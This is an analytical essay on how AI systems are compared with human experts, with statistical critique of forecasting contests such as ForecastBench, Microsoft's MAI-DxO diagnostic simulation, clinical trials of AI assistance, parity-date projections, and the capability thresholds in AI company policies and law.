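*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method. The group, whose members develop forecasting systems, predicted outcomes first from the price alone and then from the price combined with a model's forecast. Over 25 rounds, adding an ordinary language model's forecast improved the log score by about 0.001 per question, with no upward trend between 2024 and 2026. Adding superforecasters' forecasts improved the score by about 0.09, a relative increase of about 9% in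 the probability given to what actually happened.

The human figure is much less certain because it comes from 23 superforecasters and 56 questions in a single round. Specialised systems from outside developers did somewhat better than ordinary models, but the paper describes that result as fragile. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary chatbots than about a system like Cassi's.

Good Judgment also uses the market as a baseline. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's forecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races. Good Judgment calculated these scores as if the Democrat had won in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters led either way. They had been more confident than the market in the Democrats who won Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. Races on the same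 day tend to go the same way, so these 16 provide much less evidence than 16 independent questions would.

### Two entries named in advance

Two entries did beat the market price by a margin that would be significant without a correction:

| Entry | Lead over the market | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

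Dominus calculates that 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would look significantly better by chance alone, which is close to the number that did.

Dominus nevertheless argues that readers may accept these two results without a correction, because other people had singled out both entries in July, before the reanalysis. The principle is sound, since a correction compensates for picking the best of many results. Someone who names one entry before seeing any data, and tests only that one, has a 5% chance of a false positive however many other entries there are.

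The argument works for the superforecasters because the institute chose them as its human baseline in 2024, before any of the questions had resolved. The p-values appear to be one-sided. Doubling the superforecasters' p-value gives about 0.034, which is moderate evidence that they really did beat the market on those 57 questions.

The argument is much weaker for Cassi's system. The institute named it in July because it already led the market questions. The August test used largely the same data, so it mostly repeated the results that had led the institute to name the system. A clean test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

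Still, Cassi's result weakens the objection about copying, because a system that only repeated the price would score about zero, or slightly worse if it used the older price. If the lead of 0.022 is real, the system is adding information beyond the price.

Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is far less certain than either side's lead over the market. The lead is 0.0220 − 0.0173 = 0.0047, and the two intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012. This gives a 95% interval of about −0.020 to 0.029 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.70. In the original *ForecastBench* results, superforecasters beat the general public on market questions by only 0.015. The July announcement that an AI had ranked first on these questions was based on Cassi's lead. That comparison is too imprecise to rule out that the AI trails the superforecasters by more than 0.015.

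### How the human score fell without a new forecast

The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The cause was the conversion to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced in March. For market questions, it works like this:

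index = (1 − √(adjusted score + C)) × 100

C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. It rose from about 0.056 in April to 0.077 in August as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173 throughout:

- April: (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 80.3
- August: (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 75.6

On any one date, the same C applies to everyone, so the change didn't cause Cassi's system to overtake the superforecasters on market questions. But it makes comparing scores from different dates misleading. The best AI scored 75.8 in April and 76.6 in August, which looks like almost no progress, but the adjusted scores behind those figures went from about 0.002 worse than the market's to 0.022 better.

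The change also affects percentage comparisons. In April, Good Judgment wrote that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', based on Brier scores of 0.059 and 0.039. With August's value of C, the same forecasts would score 0.079 and 0.060, making the AI's error about 33% larger. The gap of 0.02 is more useful because it doesn't depend on C.

(The institute at first described the index as strictly proper, like the Brier score. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute accepted that this was an error. If it calculated the index separately for each forecast and then averaged, someone who thought an event had a 70% chance would do best by answering 100%. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores first, so its rankings are unaffected.)

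### The new superforecaster round

The institute said in July that it would hold a new superforecaster round in autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by 5 December. Good Judgment doubts that another round like the last would help much, because the new scores would soon be out of date too. It would prefer a continuing competition in which forecasters can update their answers, with questions from people who have real decisions to make.

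A single round would let researchers compare current AI systems and superforecasters on the same questions, without extrapolating from 2024. But it may be too small to settle who is ahead. With 200 independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.15 in the paired difference, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.030 or more. If the two sides' forecasts were as similar as those of the AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters, it could detect a gap as small as about 0.010, which is still twice Cassi's lead on market questions.

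## From simulated cases to medical practice

A forecasting contest on live questions is close to real forecasting work, because the questions are about real events and anyone can check the outcomes. Diagnosing a written case is only part of a doctor's job. It leaves out the physical examination, the treatment and most of the conversation with the patient, and nobody's health depends on the answer.

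To get from "the AI scored higher on this test" to "the AI would do the job better", someone has to argue roughly like this:

1. The AI diagnosed more of the test cases correctly than the physicians did.
2. The test cases resemble the patients whom physicians see.
3. Both sides had the information and help they would have at work.
4. The answers that counted as correct really were correct.
5. Patients do better when the person or system diagnosing them scores higher on such a test.
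6. Therefore patients would do better if the AI diagnosed them.

Most studies provide evidence only for the first statement. The fourth concerns the reference standard, the answer or judgement that researchers treat as correct when scoring performance. If the cases were unrepresentative or the reference standard was poor, the AI might still diagnose better than the experts, but its score wouldn't establish that.

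### Image-reading software and early chatbots

Researchers made strong claims on weak evidence long before chatbots. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a review for the BMJ, examined 81 non-randomised studies that compared image-reading software with doctors. The typical study used four experts for comparison, few enough that the choice of experts could have shifted a result by several points. In 61 of the studies, the authors claimed that the AI was comparable to the doctors or better. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, and only six of the 81 had tested the software in a real clinical setting.

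A similar review of language models, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025), pooled 83 studies published up to June 2024. The models were about 16 percentage points less accurate than expert physicians. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of non-experts, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from about −15 to +16 points, so this result doesn't show that the two were equally accurate. About three-quarters of the studies were at high risk of bias.

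Those models are obsolete, and newer ones are much better at naming the final diagnosis, but it is less clear how good they are at the earlier steps. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, in which current models were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. In the same month, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) described models as much improved at that skill. Both could be right, since models may have improved at listing possible conditions and still do it poorly.

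### How Microsoft's simulation works

Microsoft's study, published in Science on 22 October 2026, tests MAI-DxO, the simulated panel of clinicians, under conditions closer to a doctor's work than most earlier tests. Medical AI models usually receive all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). In Microsoft's simulation, the AI or physician starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else.

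*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint with the same title as the Science paper, describes the method in detail. The study used 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. A language model called the gatekeeper has access to the full case, including the diagnosis. It answers questions about the patient's history and examination, and reports the results of any test the user orders by name. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results.

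The published cases don't include every test someone might order. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when a result was missing, but users could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. It now invents a result that fits the rest of the case.

When the user commits to a diagnosis, a second language model, called the judge, scores how closely it matches the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct. A diagnosis that scores four may miss a detail, but the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

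MAI-DxO is one language model playing five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another chooses tests. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and a fifth checks for mistakes. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the five roles, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With them, the same model asked early on whether he had drunk hand sanitiser, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

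For the Science paper, the researchers added 325 emergency department cases from MIMIC, a database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### The physicians' scores in 2025 and 2026

For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain who had a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted only the 56 newest cases and gave 764 diagnoses in total. They had no time limit and took an average of 11.8 minutes per case, but they could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. The best of them got 41% right.

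| Test | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83% | 22% |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The 85.5% figure is for the most accurate version of the system, which runs several panels and combines their answers. The more precise 2026 figures come from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The 22% figure comes from a South Korean news report, 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), which also says that the physicians with references could use textbooks and internet searches.

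Those references raised the physicians' score on the journal cases by 14 points, which accounts for most of the change in Microsoft's headline claim. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system's success rate was more than four times that of experienced physicians. By October 2026 it was a little over twice the physicians' rate, although the system's score had hardly changed.

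Luck can't explain a lead of this size. The AI scored 83.2% on the 304 journal cases, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 87%, and 80.3% on the 325 emergency cases, with an interval of about 76% to 85%. The physicians' scores are less certain. But even if only five physicians took part, their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, and they answered only 56 cases of each kind, the standard error of the AI's lead would be about 8 points. The lead would still be almost six standard errors on the journal cases (47 points) and about four on the emergency cases (33.5 points).

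### Costs, and how much the panel adds

The system's cost advantage depends on its settings. In the preprint, the physicians' visits and tests cost an average of $2,963 per case. With a budget limit, MAI-DxO was more accurate than the physicians and cost less, diagnosing 79.9% of cases correctly for about $2,400 per case. Its most accurate setting reached 85.5% but cost $7,184 per case, more than twice as much as the physicians.

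Press accounts disagree about what the 2026 costs were compared with. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the system cost a half to a third as much as the physicians, while 박 gives the same saving relative to existing systems. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues estimated the costs by matching each test to a price list from one large American health system, and they acknowledge that the totals leave out patients' travel, discomfort and risk.

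Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. In 2025, o3 got 78.6% right on its own and 81.9% with an ordinary panel. That gain was not statistically significant, although the panel cut costs from $7,850 to $4,735. The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain was 11 points. IT之家 reports that the improvement in the Science paper was also largely due to better models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. A hospital with access to a strong model may therefore get most of the accuracy without Microsoft's software.

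### Journal cases and ordinary patients

The journal publishes difficult, instructive cases, so they are a poor sample of the patients doctors usually see. None of the patients in the preprint was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have one.

A test with only sick patients doesn't measure how often an AI raises false alarms, and that omission could matter a lot. Suppose that 10 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a serious disease and that an AI correctly identifies 83% of them, or about 8. If it also wrongly diagnoses the disease in 5% of the other 990, it will raise about 50 false alarms, and only about one alarm in seven will be right. If the error rate is 0.5%, there will be about 5 false alarms and most alarms will be right. The AI would score 83%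 on a test with only sick patients in both cases.

The emergency cases, the most important addition to the 2026 study, partly answer this objection. The AI's accuracy on them was only 3 points lower than on the journal cases, so it isn't limited to medical puzzles. But physicians scored 11 points higher on the emergency cases than on the journal cases, and the AI's lead shrank by more than a quarter. It might shrink further on complaints such as sore throats and back pain. ICT&health describes the emergency cases as admission records, which would leave out patients whom doctors examined and sent home.

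The physicians' 46.8% is also suspiciously low for typical emergency patients. A 2022 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, estimated that doctors make a diagnostic error in 5.7% of emergency visits, and emergency physicians objected that even this was too high. The two figures measure different things, since many visits are for cuts and sprains, and a hospital team may take days to reach the final diagnosis that one person has to make in the simulation. Still, physicians who get more than half of the cases wrong are probably doing something much harder than their usual work, or doing that work without their usual help.

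### Specialists, search engines and time

The most obvious help the physicians lacked was other doctors. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that they weren't specialists working together on difficult cases, and IT之家 notes that specialists or teams would normally handle cases like those from the journal. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, but in the simulation that doctor had to name the cancer without a specialist's help.

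Nori and colleagues had replied to this objection in the preprint. They chose generalists because the cases cover so many fields that no specialist would know them all, and they asked whether researchers should compare such systems with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. This is a fair defence of choosing generalists, but it limits the claim, because neither version shows that the AI would beat a team. That limit matters a great deal for patients at a teaching hospital, though perhaps little for those at a remote clinic with one doctor.

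Search engines were banned in 2025 because physicians might find the published case online. The 2026 study lifted the ban for one group, which made this possible again. If some physicians did find the answers, the group's 36.1% overstates their skill, and the AI's true lead is larger than 47 points.

The AI may also have seen the answers in training. In 2025 the researchers kept the 56 newest cases hidden until the system was finished. Most of these cases had appeared after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the rest. That test doesn't cover GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. If the 304 journal cases in the Science paper are the same ones, GPT-5.5 could have encountered any of them in training. The emergency cases are less likely to be in a model's training data because, as Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*, researchers need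 credentials, training and a signed agreement to get those records.

The gatekeeper is another possible source of leaks, because it has access to the diagnosis when it answers. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged eight as potentially problematic, but decided that none gave the diagnosis away. When reviewers find no leaks in n answers, the true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is about 0.6%. The physicians who were compared with the AI made about 14 requests per case, so at that rate leaks would affect at most about 8% of their cases. Leaks would also help both the physicians and the AI, since they used the same gatekeeper.

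The format probably favours the AI, because everyone worked by typing, as a language model always does. A doctor normally sees that a patient is pale or winces when standing up, but in the simulation had to think to ask. The same limitation applies to the study of real emergency patients that Michigan Public reported, in which an AI also did better than doctors. The study emphasised that the AI relied on text alone, whereas clinicians also have to interpret images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

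Time and motivation may also have affected the results. The physicians were asked to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. A doctor treating a real patient with an unexplained illness would be unlikely to stop after 12 minutes.

### When the recorded diagnosis is wrong

The journal's cases have a strong reference standard, because experts have discussed them at length and a tissue sample or definitive test often confirms the diagnosis. Ordinary hospital records are less reliable, because doctors sometimes settle on the wrong diagnosis, treat the patient for it and never learn about the mistake.

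Errors in the records can bias a comparison as well as add noise. Suppose the recorded diagnosis is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and an AI and a physician each get 720 of the other 900 right. In the 100 misrecorded cases, the AI repeats the recorded error 50 times and finds the true disease 30 times, while the physician repeats the error 10 times and finds the true disease 80 times. The AI then matches the records in 770 cases and the physician in 730, although the physician diagnosed 800 cases correctly and the AI only 750.

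| | Matches the record | Matches the truth |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 720 + 50 = 77% | 720 + 30 = 75% |
| Physician | 720 + 10 = 73% | 720 + 80 = 80% |

The AI scores 4 points higher than the physician on the test, even though it is 5 points worse at diagnosis. These numbers are invented, and the bias could equally favour the physician. But it is a concern for the emergency cases, which Nori and colleagues describe as similar in form to discharge summaries. Doctors write these summaries after they have settled on a diagnosis, and tend to emphasise the findings that fit it. If that diagnosis is wrong, a careful reader may reach the same wrong conclusion.

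The problem gets worse when researchers also score decisions. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares an AI agent called MIRA with records from the same database. Its reference standard includes the hospital's diagnosis code, the tests that the hospital's doctors requested in the first 24 hours, and the drugs they gave. An agent would depart from that standard if it ordered a useful test that the hospital skipped or left out a pointless one that the hospital ordered.

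Researchers can improve a reference standard by following patients for several months, or by having a panel of specialists review each record without knowing what the AI or the physicians answered. Where the specialists disagree, researchers can report results with and without the disputed cases.

The automated judge is a smaller worry in Microsoft's study. For the preprint, physicians regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought the judge had been too strict. Errors at that rate could change a score by a few points but couldn't produce a 33-point lead.

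### AI alone, physician alone, and physician with AI

MAI-DxO worked alone, and so did the physicians. Hospitals are more likely to give doctors an AI as an assistant, and the results of that can't be worked out from the two separate scores. It depends on how often physicians take good advice and how often they fall for bad advice:

accuracy with AI = accuracy alone + u × (share of cases where only the AI is right) − h × (share where only the physician is right)

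Here u is the share of helpful corrections that physicians accept, and h is the share of harmful corrections they accept. If a physician is right 47% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then only the AI is right in 0.53 × 0.80 = 42% of cases, and only the physician in 0.47 × 0.20 = 9%. A physician who always defers to the AI will be right 80% of the time. One who accepts 30% of the helpful corrections and 10% of the harmful ones will be right about 59% of the time, which is better than 47% but far below the AI alone.

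Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians alone, physicians using GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases either with GPT-4 and their usual references or with the references alone. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (interval 2 to 30). The model is old and there were only six cases, but the study is a clear example of an AI that outscored physicians and still did little to improve the scores of physicians who used it.

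Patients can have the same difficulty. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public a description of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. When researchers gave the language models the full description, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever methods they would normally use. Some didn't tell the model enough, and others didn't act on what it suggested. Newer models ask better questions, so the gap may be smaller now, but testing the model alone would not reveal the gap.

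The order of the comparison matters too. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone. They then saw an AI's main diagnosis and five alternatives, and diagnosed the same cases again on the same day. Comparing each physician with himself or herself cancels out differences in skill, but people sometimes correct their own mistakes on a second look. A control group that reconsidered the cases without AI would show how much of any improvement was due to the AI.

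### Trials with real patients

A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes what happens next. Two possible diagnoses may call for the same antibiotic, and some rare diseases have no treatment. An early diagnosis can also do harm if it leads to a risky biopsy for a condition that would have cleared up by itself. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish any effect on patients.

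To find out, researchers can randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without AI and follow what happens. This takes far more people than a test of diagnosis, because serious bad outcomes are uncommon and diagnosis is only one of their causes. Suppose that an AI would reduce deaths from 2.0% to 1.8%. With p₁ and p₂ as the two death rates, the number of patients needed in each group for 80% power is:

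7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

That comes to about 73,000 patients in each group. Researchers usually settle for a measure between a test score and survival, such as medical errors or missed cancers.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a collaboration between OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. The software checked clinicians' decisions during visits and warned them about possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits. The share of patients who later reported feeling better did not differ significantly between the groups, but most patients in primary care recover anyway, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Because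 the reviewers relied on written records, the software might also have made care look better than it was by leading clinicians to write better notes.

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and rated each scan for risk, so that one radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest. The main measure was interval cancers, which women discover between screenings, often because the last screening missed them. This measure is much closer to what patients care about than agreement with a reference standard is.

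Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's final results in the Lancet in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which met the trial's 20% margin for non-inferiority but did not show superiority. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The trial supports using this software while radiologists still make the decisions. It doesn't show that the software could replace them, because no woman was screened by AI alone.

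No language model has comparable evidence behind it for difficult diagnoses. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, told Michigan Public that the AI in the April study was "possibly ready for prime time". He thought the open question was how to introduce it in ways that improve care.

Microsoft is preparing to test this with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. 박 reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned. The 325 emergency cases also came from that hospital, so a good result there would need to be repeated at hospitals with different patients and records.

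## Forecasts of expert-level AI and policy thresholds

A trial with real patients can take years, and many people have to plan before the results arrive. Investors and governments want to know when AI will match experts in a field. AI companies and legislators have also written rules that apply once a system reaches a certain level of ability, which they often define by comparison with human professionals.

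### How a trend line gives a parity date

In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the best AI entries on ForecastBench 0.017 behind the superforecasters in Brier score, where lower is better. The best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year. The projection is roughly:

parity date = date of the AI's score + gap/improvement per year

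A gap of 0.017 that shrinks by 0.015 a year closes in 1.13 years. The leading entry made its forecasts in October 2025, so the gap would close in November 2026. Bastani and colleagues gave a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

Small errors in the inputs move the date a long way:

- **The human score.** If the superforecasters are really 0.005 better than they scored in 2024, parity comes four months later.
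- **The slope.** An improvement of 0.012 a year closes the gap in 17 months, and 0.018 closes it in 11.
- **The AI system.** Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and reconsiders if the two disagree. That step improved its score by nearly 0.01, about eight months of progress at the average rate.

If the human score has a standard error of 0.005 and the slope has one of 0.003 (both invented figures), the forecast date has a standard error of about five months and a 95% interval from about February 2026 to September 2027. This is close to the published interval, but it doesn't account for the choice of system or the possibility that the trend may not be linear.

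The projected date also depends on where the line starts. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.016 a year and also projected parity in November 2026. A line with that slope drawn from the best model at the time, GPT-4.5, would have reached the superforecasters in May. That date is earlier because GPT-4.5 was ahead of the trend fitted to all the record-holding models.

The January post also projected parity in June 2026 on questions generated from data series and in August on market questions. Both dates are earlier than the projected date for overall parity, even though the overall score is the average of the scores on the two types. This is probably because different models lead on each type. In October 2025, o3 was the best on data questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, so no single model had both top scores.

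A straight-line projection also assumes that each gain of 0.015 is as hard as the last. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, where one degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. If the last improvements are harder, as the institute warned they might be, the projected date is too early.

### The two projections and what happened

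Metaculus projected parity for around June 2027, seven months after the institute's date. The two organisations were measuring different things.

| | Forecasting Research Institute | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Projected parity | November 2026 | Around June 2027 |
| Human baseline | Superforecasters' median from 2024 | Professional forecasters |
| AI | Best entries, including specialised systems | Ordinary models with a standard prompt and news |
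| Questions | Yes or no, half generated from data | Written by people, some asking for numbers |

The choice of AI could account for the whole difference. Astral Codex Ten allowed nine months for the software that specialised forecasters add to a model, and subtracting nine months from June 2027 gives September 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on data questions in May 2026 and that one ranked above them on market questions in July, each only a month earlier than the institute had projected. In July it also announced likely parity overall. The Metaculus projection is harder to check because it was for single ordinary models. The summer contest that Wilson reported on 1 December found no clear difference between the Pros and the best bots, but it tested ten specialised bots combined.

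Surveys gave much later dates for when AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score. Good Judgment reports that the median answers in early 2026 were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among AI experts and 2033 among the public. Those dates now look too late, although by July no system had clearly beaten the score overall.

### What would count as expert level

The date of "parity" on the same trend line can vary widely depending on how parity is defined. The table shows when a comparison becomes more likely than not to meet each definition. It assumes that the AI's expected score reaches the superforecasters' in mid-November 2026 and keeps improving by 0.015 a year, and that each comparison has a standard error of 0.006.

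| Definition of parity | Date |
|---|---|
| No significant difference | February 2026 |
| AI's score is ahead | November 2026 |
| AI is non-inferior, margin 0.005 | April 2027 |
| AI is significantly better | August 2027 |
| The two are equivalent, margin 0.005 | Never |

The last definition fails because the confidence interval extends 0.012 on either side, which is too wide to fit inside the margin. The first and fourth dates are nineteen months apart, even though the AI and the experts are the same throughout. A forecast of "parity" that doesn't name a margin and a test could therefore be judged correct by one checker and more than a year off by another.

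The most ambitious recent question about expert-level AI appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when artificial general intelligence would exist, and defined it as a commercially available system that:

- outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 performance
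- does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation
- costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. Including that chance moves the experts' median date to around 2057, based on rough interpolation between their published dates.

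The question defines its comparator unusually clearly. It fixes human performance at 2025 levels, so professionals who improve by using AI don't move the target. A footnote in the same post makes this less clear by describing the standard as top human performance on the vast majority of tasks. The question also sets no margin by which AI must exceed human performance, and the test it implies would be hard to run. In a sample of 30 accountants, the third best is on average at the 90th percentile of the profession, but could easily be anywhere from the 78th to the 98th.

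The condition "every occupation" is even harder to test. GDPval covers 44 occupations. If an AI met the standard in all 44, and each independent test had an 80% chance of showing this for its occupation, all 44 tests would succeed about once in 18,000 attempts. If each test had a 95% chance, all 44 would succeed about one time in ten.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by counting AGI as existing, in its survey, when more than half of the panel agrees that it does. This guarantees an answer, but panellists are then forecasting each other's judgement as well as the technology. Such forecasts are also easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, needed a correction over an earlier question of this kind. A forecast that 20% of the panel will choose a scenario doesn't mean that the scenario has a 20% chance of happening.

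Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use a different test for their "superhuman AI researcher", which they expect in 2027. An AI passes roughly when a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The comparison is very precise, but no company will ever face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess which option it would prefer.

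A narrower forecasting question is easier to settle. One example is whether Metaculus's ten best bots will be non-inferior to its Pros on all the questions both teams answer in 2027, meaning that the 95% interval for the bots' score minus the Pros' score stays above −2 points. The two 2026 contests combined would fail this test because their interval extends down to −4.1. If the teams were equally good, the bots would need about 640 questions to have an 80% chance of passing, so the forecasting question should also include a rule for what happens if Metaculus asks fewer.

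### Thresholds in company frameworks and law

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company policy or a law requires action, such as stronger security or limits on who may use a model. Companies revise these policies often. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy all compared AI with some kind of researcher.

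The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 cover the same risks. The EU code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a model could provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

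| Document | Threshold, in paraphrase | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology ("High") | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond 2021 tools, to create known threats | Automated tests, deeper studies where needed, and an internal group's judgement |
| OpenAI, AI research ("High") | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Fully automates any Google team working on improving AI, at similar cost | Tests meant to give warning before a model reaches the level |
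| Anthropic, AI research (May 2025) | Fully automates an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | A documented case that the model is still well short of the level |
| EU code | Developers set their own measurable tiers of capability | Rigorous, reproducible tests, plus a safety margin |
| California SB 53 | "Expert-level assistance" with such weapons, where it could contribute to a catastrophe | Developers publish how they set and assess thresholds |

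None of these specifies how many experts to test or how close an AI must come to their performance to count as matching them. California's law doesn't define "expert-level". The term could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help that lets a beginner perform roughly like an expert. Researchers can test for the first by comparing the AI's answers with those of experts. To test for the second, they have to measure how much better beginners with the AI do than beginners without it.

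The EU code's safety margin requires a developer to allow for errors in its tests and for improvements after them, so the developer should act before its best estimate reaches the tier. This margin works differently from the one in an equivalence test.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used it in their safety evaluations. Virologists wrote its 322 questions, which cover practical laboratory problems. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

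For the baseline, 36 virologists answered questions matched to their specialities. They could search the internet but couldn't use language models. They averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. When o3 was compared with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, it did better than 94% of the virologists.

Giving specialists questions in their own fields avoids the weakness of testing generalists on everything. Chance can't explain o3's lead of nearly 22 points over the experts. With 322 questions, o3's score has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Even if the experts' average had a standard error of 4 points, the lead would be more than four times the standard error of the difference.

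The 94% is imprecise because it comes from only 36 people, 34 of whom o3 outscored. If they were a random sample of virologists, the 95% interval for the share o3 would beat is about 82% to 98%. Each person answered only some of the questions, so luck also affected their scores. That probably made o3's advantage look smaller, because a virologist weaker than o3 could sometimes outscore it by chance.

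The test is good evidence that o3 could answer such questions better than most specialists. But OpenAI's biology threshold is about how much a model helps a novice, which depends on whether the novice asks the right questions and can carry out the work. In the study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public did far worse with language models than the models did alone. A very low score would have been reassuring, since a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help with them.

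### METR's comparison with skilled humans

For thresholds on AI research, the best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers estimate how long a human expert takes on each task, then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

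probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. If β is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours.

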